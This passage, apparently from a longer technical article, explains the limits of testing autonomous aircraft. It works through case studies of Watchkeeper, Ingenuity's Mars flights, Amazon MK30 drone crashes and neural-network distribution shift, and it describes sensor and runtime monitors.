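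In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Dolores Wallace and Albert Gallo examined known failures in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database, and counted how many factors had to coincide to trigger each one. One or two factors were enough for 97% of the medical-device failures and 70% of the server failures. None of the failures they examined needed more than six.

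A single test with 30 conditions covers 435 pairs of conditions, so eight well-chosen tests can include every possible pair of values. One of NIST's teaching examples has 34 on-off switches, with 17 billion possible combinations of settings. Covering every combination of settings for any three switches takes 33 tests, and covering every combination for any four takes 85.

Three of the conditions that coincided in the WK006 crash illustrate the method. The four tests below cover all the pairs.

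| Test | Cloud at the Connect Point | Sharp descent after it | Master Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. But no row has three yeses, the combination that destroyed the aircraft. A different set of four tests would cover the pairs equally well and happen to include it. Testing all eight combinations of the three columns would be certain to include it.

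However, this works only for factors on the list. A tester who did not know that cloud could reflect a laser beam back to the altimeter would have no reason to add a column for cloud. Simulation has the same weakness. If a simulator's programmers assumed that laser altimeters always give the true height, the simulated Watchkeeper could land safely in all 1.07 billion runs.

Kuhn's evidence is also limited to failures that people had already found and reported. A failure that occurs only when eight factors coincide would be rare, so it might not appear in the records even if the software contained many faults of that kind.

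### A line on every map

Testing can also miss a well-known condition. In February 2007, a group of crewed US Air Force F-22 fighters was flying from Hawaii to Japan when several of their computer systems reportedly failed at the international date line. The pilots followed their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii. Engineers corrected the software, and the fighters reached Japan about a week later than planned.

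The best-known account comes from Don Sheppard, a retired Air Force general who was not on the flight. Speaking as a commentator on CNN, he said the aircraft had lost their navigation and parts of their fuel and communications systems. The Air Force acknowledged a navigation software problem, but no detailed technical report appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the software mishandled the change of date or the change in longitude, which jumps from 180 degrees west to 180 degrees east close to the International Date Line.

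If Sheppard's account is broadly right, a single factor triggered the problem, and a simulated flight across the line might have revealed it. Either nobody ran such a test or the test did not reproduce what happened in the air. The designers could easily foresee the crossing, but they did not foresee its effect on their software.

### What a clean record can show

Testers can also fly many ordinary missions and count the failures. If there are none, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3 divided by the number of flights, with 95% confidence. For example, 3,000 flights without a failure support a limit of about 1 in 1,000.

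To derive the rule, ask how unreliable an aircraft could be and still have a clean record. If each flight fails with probability p, the chance of n flights without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this probability is about 0.05, so an aircraft that failed more often than once in 1,000 flights would have less than a 5% chance of completing the series without a failure. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

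The true failure rate may be far lower than the limit, but the test flights cannot show that. A single failure during testing raises the limit to about 4.7 divided by the number of flights, so the testers would need about 4,700 flights in total to support a limit of 1 in 1,000.

These numbers become impractical at the reliability people expect of aircraft. *System Design in the Era of IoT* (Sifakis, 2018) reports that certification standards require about 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, or one in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion failure-free hours to demonstrate this, which would take a thousand aircraft flying nonstop more than 340 years. For non-critical software, for which Sifakis gives a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, 30,000 hours would be enough.

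Because testing cannot cover every case, manufacturers of critical systems have to analyze the design as well as test it. In formal verification, engineers check exhaustively that a mathematical model of the system has a stated property. The result applies to the real system only if the model represents it accurately, and somebody still has to choose the right property. Sifakis considers critical-system design under current standards practical only for small systems of perhaps hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Endsley put the F-35 fighter at more than eight million lines.

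The rule of three also assumes that each flight has the same, independent chance of failure, that the testers notice every failure and that the aircraft does not change. Sifakis describes how aircraft makers meet this last condition by storing enough microprocessors for an estimated 50 years of production, because nobody may modify the certified product. Strictly, a software update creates a new system, so the count of failure-free flights starts again unless engineers can show that the change does not affect the earlier results.

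The most important assumption is that future flights will resemble the test flights. Suppose that testers fly 3,000 missions in clear weather without a crash, which seems to limit the failure rate to 1 in 1,000. If one mission in 50 ends in low cloud once the aircraft is in service, and half of those crash, the actual rate would be 1 in 100, ten times that limit. For the same reason, Watchkeeper's good landings in clear air were weak evidence that it could land safely in cloud.

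### Estimating how much remains unseen

A clean record can still help estimate the chance of a surprise. Alan Turing devised a method for this during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations.

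Suppose an operator logs 10,000 flights and files each one under the most unusual event that occurred, such as hail or a flock of geese, or under "nothing unusual". If 60 kinds of event appear exactly once, the chance that the next flight will encounter a new kind is about 60 in 10,000, or 0.6%. At 100 flights a day, the operator could expect a new kind of event roughly every two days at first.

In the log of 10,000 flights, 60 had an event that appears in no other flight. Each of those events would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 9,999 flights. If the next flight comes from the same mixture of conditions, its chance of producing a new event should be about the same, 60 in 10,000 or 0.6%.

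The estimate does not show what the new event will be or how dangerous it is. It also depends on how people categorize what they see. An operator who records every bird as "bird" will have fewer categories with only one entry than an operator who records the species, and will get a lower estimate from the same flights. Operators should therefore use categories that matter to the software, such as whether an object shows up on radar.

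Both methods assume that conditions stay the same, which a military operator can seldom count on. Moving a fleet from a desert to the Arctic immediately changes the mix of events it encounters, and no number of peacetime flights can measure how often an enemy will create conditions unlike those in the tests.

### Koopman's argument about rare events

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, has argued that fixing each surprise as it appears may bring very little improvement. The total risk may be spread over so many rare situations that an engineering team will never see most of them, and removing the few it has seen barely changes the total. He calls such a distribution heavy-tailed.

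The invented figures below compare two fleets that each encounter about one surprise per 1,000 flights. Engineers observe 100,000 flights, then fix every kind of surprise in the log.

| | Few common kinds | Many rare kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise that exist | 10 | 100,000 |
| Frequency of each kind | 1 in 10,000 flights | 1 in 100 million flights |
| Surprises in 100,000 flights | about 100 | about 100 |
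| Different kinds in the log | 10 | about 100 |
| Surprises in the next 100,000 flights | almost none | about 100 |

The second team has made about ten times as many repairs as the first, but it has dealt with only 100 of 100,000 kinds of surprise, which reduces the rate of surprises by 0.1%. Before the repairs, both fleets had the same overall record, but the Good-Turing estimate would have distinguished them because nearly every event in the second log appears only once. It would put the chance of a new kind of surprise at about 0.1% per flight for the second fleet and close to zero for the first.

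Koopman's argument assumes that the distribution is heavy-tailed, but only operating data can show whether this is true for a particular aircraft. Roads are also more crowded than most airspace, so conclusions about cars may be too pessimistic for a drone at high altitude, though less so for one delivering parcels in a city.

The table also assumes that each repair removes only one kind of surprise, but a good repair may remove many. Programming Watchkeeper to recognise low cloud would fix one cause of false altimeter readings. Checking the laser height against the GPS height could also catch large errors from smoke or a source nobody had thought of. The argument is therefore strongest against repairs made case by case.

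Endsley wanted validation tests to check whether a system degrades gracefully and how well it works with people. A tester can block an aircraft's camera or feed its computer false heights without knowing what might cause either problem in service. Such tests show how the aircraft behaves in a whole class of missing cases, though they don't find the cases themselves.

### What the US military requires

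The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets US policy on testing autonomous weapons. It applies to weapons that select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and to semi-autonomous weapons that attack only what an operator has selected. It excludes unarmed platforms, so an accident like the Global Hawk's would fall under other rules.

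The version of the directive that took effect on 25 January 2023 may soon change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* later described the update as still pending. As of autumn 2026, the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version.

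U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires both developmental testing, in which engineers check an autonomous weapon's design as they build it, and operational testing, which examines how the weapon performs in realistic use. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. If the weapon cannot complete an attack within its commander's intended limits, it must stop or ask an operator for more input.

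Several provisions deal with situations the designers missed. Testers must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", and the definition of failure includes unanticipated situations on the battlefield. After the initial operational tests, the services must watch for changes in the design or the surroundings that call for more testing. This monitoring partly addresses the weakest assumption of the rule of three, because someone must check whether conditions still resemble those of the tests.

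The directive also covers software changes. Testing must identify any new operating states. The state transition matrix describes how a system can move from one state to another, and changing it may require a new operational test of the whole system. In Watchkeeper's case, the matrix would include the steps from Standby to Free Roll. But changing a threshold, such as the height at which the touch window opens, could make the aircraft behave differently without altering the matrix. Testers would have to catch that difference under the general requirement to test changes.

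Before the military services field a weapon that needs senior review, officials must also verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Quick reprogramming would help a great deal if surprises came from a few common causes, but much less if they came from many rare ones, which is the heavy-tailed case that concerns Koopman.

The directive sets no minimum number of tests and no maximum failure rate. It assigns oversight of minimum thresholds to the under secretary for research and engineering, and defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting mission objectives. A single standard for every weapon would make little sense, but without a published threshold, an outsider cannot tell whether 300 flights without a failure would be enough or whether 30,000 would be needed.

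### Testing in 2025 and 2026

General Atomics first flew the YFQ-42A in August 2025, and Anduril first flew its competing YFQ-44A in October. Public announcements about such aircraft mostly cover milestones and seldom include the number of flights, the conditions or the kinds of unexpected event. People outside the programme need these details to apply the rule of three or the Good-Turing estimate.

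The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six of the 10 said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, some were at an early stage, and they included surveillance and decision-making tools as well as weapons. The uncertainty about monitoring still matters, because tests before deployment cannot reveal how conditions will change afterwards.

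Testers also face pressure to work faster. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a command for autonomous warfare and try out a way of buying equipment that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* names a Pentagon portfolio office as the body to watch for developmental testing and a joint task force for operational testing, training and deployment. The task force will use the aircraft, so it should know which conditions are realistic, but it may also have an interest in passing the aircraft quickly.

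Gallego (2026), a US senator, had raised a similar concern in a letter to Hegseth about the update to the directive, asking how the department would limit the risks if a revision accelerated fielding or compressed testing. Simulation and automated tools can run more tests in less time, so a faster schedule does not have to mean fewer tests. But these tools cannot make a rare event that nobody has thought to simulate occur any sooner.

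The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks the programmes from outside. A Senate committee proposed writing the directive's review process into law and making the director's office responsible for ensuring the weapons work in realistic conditions. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

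The committee's text would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the services also recorded the number of flights, analysts could estimate how often new kinds of event were still appearing. Near misses would be especially useful, because an unusual event that does no damage on one flight may be the only warning before the same kind of event causes a crash on another.

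## When sensors and perception meet conditions they were not built for

An aircraft's control software acts on estimates of height, speed, tilt and nearby objects, which other software calculates from sensor readings. If an estimate is wrong, the aircraft can do the wrong thing even when every rule for acting on it is sound. WK006 was destroyed because its computer wrongly recorded a touchdown and then pushed the nose down, which is sensible after a real touchdown.

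Feedback control can hide such errors. Suppose a hovering drone is drifting sideways at 2 metres per second, but its software estimates the speed as zero. The controller compares the estimate with its target, which is also zero, finds no difference and does nothing. In general,

true speed = estimated speed + error

A good controller holds the estimated speed at the target, so whatever error remains becomes real motion. Better steering cannot remove it.

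### How Ingenuity measured its speed

NASA's Ingenuity, a 1.8 kg helicopter that travelled to Mars with the Perseverance rover, depended heavily on its estimate of its position and motion. Mars has no GPS and no strong magnetic field, and the radio delay from Earth rules out a remote pilot. Grip, Lam and colleagues describe the sensors Ingenuity used instead in *Flight Control System for NASA's Mars Helicopter*. An inertial unit measured acceleration and rotation, a laser rangefinder measured the distance to the ground, and a downward-facing camera took 30 black-and-white images a second. A tilt sensor set the starting values before take-off.

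In flight, the software went through these steps:

1. It added up the accelerations and rotations to predict the helicopter's position, speed and tilt.
2. In one image, the base image, it picked out corner-like points with strong contrast, such as the edge of a pebble. It kept up to 28 points in each of nine tiles.
3. It calculated where each point lay on the ground, on the assumption that the ground was a flat surface of known slope.
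4. It predicted where those points should appear in the next images if the helicopter had moved as step 1 predicted.
5. It searched the new images for the small patch around each point and threw out matches that disagreed with the rest.
6. It used the remaining gaps between predicted and actual positions to correct the estimate.

The geometry is simple when the camera looks straight down:

speed = height × angle moved (in radians) ÷ time

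*Vision-Based Navigation for Mars Helicopters*, a set of slides by navigation team member Delaune (2021), reports that each pixel covered 3.6 thousandths of a radian. From 12 metres up, that is about 4.3 cm of ground. A one-pixel shift between successive images therefore implies a speed of 1.3 metres per second, while the landing gear could tolerate only 0.5 metres per second sideways. The software reduced this problem by keeping the same base image for a third of a second. Over that interval, a one-pixel error changes the speed by only about 0.13 metres per second. Combining points shrinks the error further, but the method needs many of them.

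Step 6 used a standard technique called a Kalman filter, which in its simplest form is

new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − predicted measurement)

The gain is larger when the measurement is more certain than the prediction. If the software predicts 1.0 metre per second, the camera indicates 1.4 and the gain is 0.5, the new estimate is 1.2. A wrong measurement pulls a good prediction towards a false value. Without a measurement, the software has only its prediction, whose errors grow with time. Ingenuity had trouble on Flight 6 because of wrong measurements and on Flight 72 because it had too few.

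### Beyond flat, pebbly ground

The designers assumed flat ground because a single camera cannot distinguish slow movement close to the ground from fast movement high above it. The rangefinder measures the distance to one spot, and assuming flat ground lets the software calculate the distance to every other point in the image. If the helicopter is 10 metres up and a pebble sits on a 1-metre rise, the pebble is 9 metres below the camera. It crosses the image faster than the software expects, and a speed estimate based on that pebble alone would be 11% too high.

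Grip and colleagues accepted this weakness for a short demonstration and planned flights over ground whose height varied by about 10% of the flight height. Before Ingenuity landed, Brockers, Delaune and colleagues wrote in *Advanced Navigation for Future Mars Rotorcraft* that the helicopter could fly only over "benign, flat and level terrain". This design limit was therefore documented, and the operators knew about it.

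They went far beyond it after the demonstration succeeded. The table combines Delaune's design figures with the final totals from NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024).

| | Designed for | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | Up to 5 in 30 days | 72 in almost three years |
| Longest flight | 300 m | 704 m |
| Flight time | 90 seconds | 170 seconds by the end of 2021 |
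| Height above ground | 5 m | 12 m by the end of 2021 |
| Terrain | Flat and pebbly | Craters, slopes and finally steep, smooth sand ripples |

Ingenuity's navigation algorithm assumed flat ground, but the route planned for Flight 9, in July 2021, dipped into an eroded crater and crossed undulating ground. NASA's *Flight 9 Was a Nail-Biter, but Ingenuity Came Through With Flying Colors* explains that the operators could not remove this assumption from the algorithm, so they planned around it. They simulated the flight beforehand, slowed the helicopter where it entered the crater, adjusted the navigation settings and chose a landing area with a radius of 50 metres. Ingenuity landed 47 metres from the centre.

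Most of that miss came from navigation. Delaune put the position error at 38.5 metres, or about 6% of the distance flown, compared with 2% or less on the first five flights. He also noted that the speed estimates on these harder flights stayed accurate enough for smooth control. A helicopter can land safely 40 metres from its target if the ground there is suitable, but a speed error of a few metres per second at touchdown can break it.

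Earlier tests on Earth had also shown this. Grip and colleagues reported that the navigation system degraded gracefully when they pushed it beyond its normal envelope, mainly by losing track of its position. They also simulated 247 flights with random terrain shapes, surface textures and winds, and every landing stayed well within the limits. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.2% on the failure rate, but only for the mixture of conditions in the simulator. These results were good evidence of graceful behaviour over uneven ground, but the aircraft may still cope badly with ground that has no visible texture, because it then loses the visual measurements it relies on.

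### Flight 72

By late 2023 Ingenuity had reached a part of Jezero Crater filled with steep sand ripples. On 22 December, Flight 70 crossed the widest stretch of nearly featureless sand the helicopter had flown over, according to NASA JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024). The camera could still photograph the ripples, but smooth sand has few sharp corners to track.

Travis Brown, Ingenuity's chief engineer, said the navigation system was "starting to struggle" on Flight 70, as SpaceNews reported from a briefing in December 2024. On Flight 71, the trouble triggered an emergency landing. The helicopter touched down moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, which was five times the design limit and gave it 25 times the sideways kinetic energy. It bounced and ploughed through the sand but did not appear to be damaged.

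The operators planned Ingenuity's Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, as a short vertical hop to check the helicopter and find out where it was. Ingenuity climbed to 12 metres, hovered and took pictures. It began to descend 19 seconds after take-off. At about 20 seconds, its navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and out of contact.

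The descent took about 13 seconds, close to what Ingenuity needed at its planned rate of 1 metre per second. Its vertical speed was therefore probably near normal, as expected, because the rangefinder could measure height without pebbles. The problem was its sideways speed. In the sequence NASA JPL considers most likely, the helicopter hit the slope of a ripple while moving fast sideways, then pitched and rolled. The sudden rotation overloaded the blades and snapped all four about a third of the way from the tip. Vibration tore the rest of one blade from its root, and the resulting demand for power cut off communication.

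A rough calculation shows why a few seconds without the camera matter. Suppose the software's estimate of tilt is wrong by one degree. It then mistakes a small part of gravity for sideways acceleration. Martian gravity is about 3.7 metres per second squared, so the mistake is

3.7 × sin(1°) ≈ 0.065 metres per second squared

After 12 seconds this adds up to a speed error of almost 0.8 metres per second, already above the landing limit. The one-degree error is made up for this example, and a few false matches between patches of sand could have made the actual estimate worse.

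NASA's explanation of the navigation failure is stronger than its explanation of the final second, because the radio link failed early and the photographs arrived only days later. Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, called the lack of texture the most likely of several possible explanations and said that steep local slopes may have contributed. He also said that wear or unnoticed damage from Flight 71 could have caused the blades to break just before landing. Either possibility would change the account of how the blades failed, but the tracking data would still show that the software had too little texture to track.

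NASA had designed the machine for five flights and lost it on the 72nd, so the loss is weak evidence against the decision to keep flying. But it shows how narrow the transition zone can be. Flight 70 was within past experience, Flight 71 exceeded the landing limit by a wide margin, and the mission ended with Flight 72.

### Why Ingenuity survived Flight 6

Flight 6, on 22 May 2021, went wrong even though the camera could track the ground. The helicopter had nearly finished a 150-metre leg at 4 metres per second when a fault in the image pipeline lost one image. Every later image then reached the navigation software with the wrong timestamp, according to NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by Grip.

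The wrong times corrupted step 4, because the software predicted what the camera should have recorded at a different moment from when it took the picture. Suppose the error was one image interval, or a thirtieth of a second. A helicopter rotating at 20 degrees per second turns two-thirds of a degree in that time, which shifts the view from 10 metres up by about 12 cm. The software could register the shift as travel and command a correction, which would tilt the helicopter and produce another mismatch. Ingenuity rocked back and forth by more than 20 degrees for the rest of the flight but landed within about 5 metres of its target.

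Grip credited several design margins. Engineers had built the control system to stay stable despite considerable errors, including in timing, though earlier flights had never needed the full margin. The rotors, actuators and batteries could also work harder in bursts, as was necessary during the rocking. Grip and colleagues gave the maximum thrust as 130% to 160% of the helicopter's weight, depending on air density.

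The landing procedure helped as well. Ingenuity stopped using camera images at an estimated height of 1 metre, a precaution against dust and sudden jumps in the estimate. On Flight 6 this removed the source of the false corrections, so the helicopter stopped rocking, levelled itself and touched down at its normal speed. A one-degree tilt error would add only about 0.065 metres per second to the velocity error during a second without the camera. On Flight 72 the software had too few features for almost the entire descent, so the error had about 12 times as long to grow.

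The aircraft survived a malfunction on Flight 6 in 2021 because its design left margins for errors in size and timing. On Flight 72, nothing in the navigation system is known to have malfunctioned. The aircraft was lost because the sand beneath it did not contain the information the system needed, which those margins could not supply.

NASA's engineers recommended that future helicopters navigate better over terrain with few features. Much of the earlier work had addressed the assumption that the ground is flat. Delaune's slides describe a successor method that joins neighbouring points into small triangles and assumes only that each triangle is flat, so it can follow rough ground. This would help the larger helicopter in *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024), which could explore canyons where the elevation varies by as much as 8,000 metres within a short distance. But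 the method still has to track three points for each triangle, so it would probably fail over bare sand too unless engineers added another source of information.

### Amazon's MK30 crashes

A sensor can also report a clear but false value. On 16 December 2024, Amazon was testing its MK30 delivery drone at a range in Pendleton, Oregon. One drone dropped a package at a mock house, climbed to 217 feet (66 metres) and cut power to its propellers. Four minutes later a second drone did the same at 183 feet (56 metres) above a taxiway, according to DroneXL's *Why Amazon MK30 Drones Crashed* (2025).

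The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States, attributed the loss of power to "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update". RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces this finding from the board's record. SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes*, which carries a Bloomberg story based on NTSB documents, reports that the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, gave faulty readings. As a result, the software registered a landing and shut down the propellers. This response is sensible when a drone is on a customer's lawn, but at 66 metres it leaves less than four seconds before impact, ignoring air resistance.

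Sources disagree about the role of rain. Bloomberg reported that the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain, and DroneXL mentions light rain that day. According to Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB's final report records no rain in the area. The accident record classes the weather as suitable for flying by sight, but that category depends on visibility and cloud, so it does not rule out drizzle. The finding of probable cause mentions only the update.

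The weather affects whether the crashes count as brittleness. If rain confused the lidar, they closely resemble the loss of WK006 in cloud. If the air was dry, the update made the drone fail in ordinary conditions, and the crashes are better attributed to a software fault. The evidence for the faulty update is much stronger than the evidence for rain.

The drone also lacked the squat switches that its predecessor, the MK27, used as landing sensors. Futurism's *Droning On* describes them as two metal prongs under the body that the ground pushes in on landing. Three people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that such a backup might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called the reporting misleading. In Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a spokesperson said the company had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, and that the MK30 met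 federal requirements and was safer and more reliable than earlier models.

A switch would have helped if the software had kept the propellers running until the prongs were pressed in, because nothing presses on them at 66 metres. Switches can also fail, as the Hermes 450's designers found. A switch jammed in the pressed position gives no protection, and one that never closes could leave the propellers spinning beside a customer. Amazon's replacement could work equally well, as long as it did not use the same lidar readings.

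A second check helps much less when its errors share a cause with the first's. Suppose, for illustration, that the lidar falsely indicates a landing on one flight in 10,000 and a separate switch makes the same error equally often. If the errors are independent, they occur together on one flight in 100 million. But if a single cause, such as a shared software error, produces both false signals on one flight in 100,000, the combined rate is about one in 100,000. The second check then reduces crashes by a factor of about 10 instead of 10,000.

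Two similar crashes within four minutes suggest a shared cause. *Flying* reports that another pair of Amazon drones later crashed into the same obstacle within minutes of each other, and that the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association then called for an examination of what looked like a systemic problem.

Software can also compare a reading with what is physically possible. In an outdoor test of the newer navigation system for Mars, Delaune's rangefinder hit a street light 7 metres tall. The program rejected the reading because it was too far from the predicted distance, and the estimate did not suffer. Such a check divides the gap by the expected uncertainty:

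(reading − prediction) ÷ expected error

If a drone predicts a distance of 66 metres, give or take 1 metre, and its sensor suddenly reads 0.3 metres, the reading is about 66 times that margin below the prediction. Almost any threshold would reject it. Checking readings against predictions in this way is less effective when an error builds up slowly, and it can reject correct readings once the prediction has drifted.

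### Learned perception and distribution shift

Ingenuity's engineers wrote down the assumption that the ground was flat. In learned perception, such assumptions come from the training data. Engineers show a neural network thousands or millions of labelled images, and an algorithm adjusts the network's numbers until its answers match the labels. The network may rely on any pattern that worked in those images, including patterns that nobody noticed. If every photograph of a runway shows dry tarmac, the network may depend on the tarmac's brightness, which snow hides.

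Distribution shift is a difference between the data a learned system was trained on and the data it receives in use. Familiar objects may look different because of fog or a new camera, and road signs may follow a foreign style. The system may also encounter kinds of object that its training images did not include.

A change in how often familiar objects appear can also cause trouble, even when the network recognises each of them as reliably as before. For example, a search drone's detector might raise an alarm for 95% of images that contain a person and 1% of images that do not.

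| | Busy park | Empty desert |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Images with a person | 1,000 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 950 | 9 or 10 |
| False alarms | 90 | about 100 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 91% | 9% |

An operator who learned in the park to act on every alarm would be wrong nine times out of ten in the desert, even though the detector's two error rates were the same in both places.

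Several well-known studies from 2018 to 2021 measured how much accuracy networks lose under such changes. Newer systems learn from far more data, so the figures describe systems of that period, not current ones.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new photographs by following the original procedure for a standard test set as closely as they could. Existing classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs, even though nobody had tried to make them harder. Good results on the original set had overstated how well the classifiers would perform even on very similar images.

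New places and later years made more difference. In *WILDS* (2021), Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to identify buildings and land use in satellite images, then tested it on images from later years. It was right about 53% of the time overall but only about 32% in Africa, where it did worst. Someone planning to use the network in Africa would have missed most of that weakness by looking only at the worldwide average.

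In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Claudio Michaelis and colleagues (2019) added artificial fog, snow, blur and other distortions to photographs, including street scenes, and tested standard object detectors on them. Performance fell to between 30% and 60% of its level on the clean originals. Artificial weather lets researchers change one thing at a time, but it leaves out much of what real weather does, such as snow covering lane markings and changing what pedestrians wear.

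Training on distorted images helps, but the benefit may not carry over to other kinds of distortion. In *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on a particular distortion could outperform people on it and still do very badly on another. Training on images with scattered black and white dots did not prepare a network for a different kind of random grain, even though the two can look much alike to a person. Similarly, adding fog to the training data may not prepare a network for smoke.

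### Why a classifier cannot answer "none of these"

A loss of accuracy would be less dangerous if the network's confidence always fell with it, because the aircraft could then slow down or ask for help. Many classifiers cannot be relied on for this, partly because of how they calculate confidence. They give each known class a score and then convert the scores into percentages with a formula called softmax:

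share of class A = e^(score of A) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all classes

The shares a classifier assigns to its categories always add up to 100%. If a delivery drone's classifier recognizes only lawn, driveway and water, it will split the full 100% among those three even when its camera is pointing at a green tarpaulin over an empty swimming pool.

| Class | Score | Share | Score minus 10 | Share |
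|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 4 | 93.6% | −6 | 93.6% |
| Driveway | 1 | 4.7% | −9 | 4.7% |
| Water | 0 | 1.7% | −10 | 1.7% |

Subtracting 10 from every score leaves the percentages unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The 93.6% therefore measures only how "lawn" scored relative to the other two options, not how much the tarpaulin looks like a lawn. A rule that rejects any answer below 90% would accept this one.

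Adding an "other" class helps with the kinds of object that engineers include in it, but they have to choose those examples in advance. Another option is to score each class separately, as a yes-or-no question, so that an object can score low on all of them and be labelled "none of these". Even then, a network can give a high score to an unfamiliar object that shares a colour or texture with a known one.

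A neural network can be very confident about a meaningless input. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel (2017) fed random noise to a network that recognised handwritten digits, and it classified the noise as a digit with 91% confidence. They also found that confidence tended to be lower for misclassified or unfamiliar inputs than for correctly classified ones, so it is somewhat informative even though it is a poor guide to the chance of being right.

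Engineers can make the percentages match the network's accuracy more closely on familiar data. One method is temperature scaling, which Chuan Guo and colleagues recommended in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). This method divides all the scores by a fixed number before applying softmax. Dividing the scores for the tarpaulin by 2 reduces "lawn" from 93.6% to 73.6%. Engineers choose the divisor by comparing the network's confidence with its accuracy on labelled images, which normally come from the same source as the training data.

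Temperature scaling can fail under distribution shift, when a model meets data unlike the data it was trained on. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues (2019) compared several methods on test data that they made steadily less like the training data. Confidence became less reliable as the shift grew, even after temperature scaling on familiar data. Combining several separately trained networks worked better, because networks that give the same answer on familiar images may give different answers on strange ones. However, an aircraft then has to carry several times the computing power, and the networks can still make the same mistake if they were all trained on the same images.

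## How a system can notice that it has left its envelope

A neural network's confidence can stay high on inputs unlike its training data, so engineers usually rely on separate software, called a runtime monitor, to detect trouble. Four kinds of monitor are common, and each reads measurements from the aircraft during operation, checks whether the system is still within stated limits, and produces a warning, a score or a command to change mode.

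| Monitor | Takes in | Puts out | Misses trouble when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range check | One measurement and a limit | Inside or outside | Nobody set a limit on the variable that matters |
| Comparison of redundant sensors | Several measurements of the same quantity | An agreed value and a list of sensors to ignore | Most of the sensors share an error |
| Prediction-error test | A measurement, a prediction and the expected spread of the gap between them | A score that rises as the gap becomes more surprising | The error grows slowly, or the expected spread is too wide |
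| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | An image or other input, and a summary of the training data | A score for how unusual the input is | The input resembles the training data in the features the detector uses |

### Range checks and redundant sensors

*Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), an accident report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, lists several range checks for the Newton 2.2, a small quadcopter that the Chinese company Damoda makes for light shows. The ground computer shows a T error when a drone is more than 0.8 metres from its planned position, a B error when its battery voltage is low, and an F error when it crosses the geofence, the programmed boundary of the flying area. A drone that crosses the geofence turns back automatically, and if it stays outside, its motors shut down.

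Checks like these cover only the variables somebody chose, and they usually test each variable separately. Suppose an aircraft stalls at 50 knots in level flight, and its monitor allows any speed above 55 knots and any bank angle up to 60 degrees. In a level turn at 60 degrees, the wings must produce twice the normal lift, which raises the stall speed by a factor of the square root of two, to about 71 knots. The aircraft could therefore stall at 65 knots while passing both checks.

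Comparing sensors deals with a different problem, a measurement that is plausible but false. If three altimeters read 50, 51 and 12 metres, the software can take the middle value, 50, and ignore the outlier. But if cloud makes two of them read 12, much as it caused false readings from both of WK006's lasers, the middle value is 12 and the software ignores the only correct reading.

An Airbus A320 crashed off Perpignan, France, in November 2008 after a failure of this kind, killing all seven people on board. French investigators found that when workers rinsed the aircraft before painting it, water entered two of its three angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the air meets the wing. The water froze in flight and jammed both sensors at similar angles. The third still moved, but a majority vote would have accepted the two wrong readings. The crew then slowed down to test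 the automatic protection against stalling, which depended on those sensors.

Sensors that work on different physical principles, such as a laser and a barometer, are less likely to share an error.

### Testing a prediction error

A prediction-error test, like the one that rejected the street-light reading in Delaune's outdoor test, needs only one sensor. Engineers usually square the gap between reading and prediction, which gives the normalised squared error:

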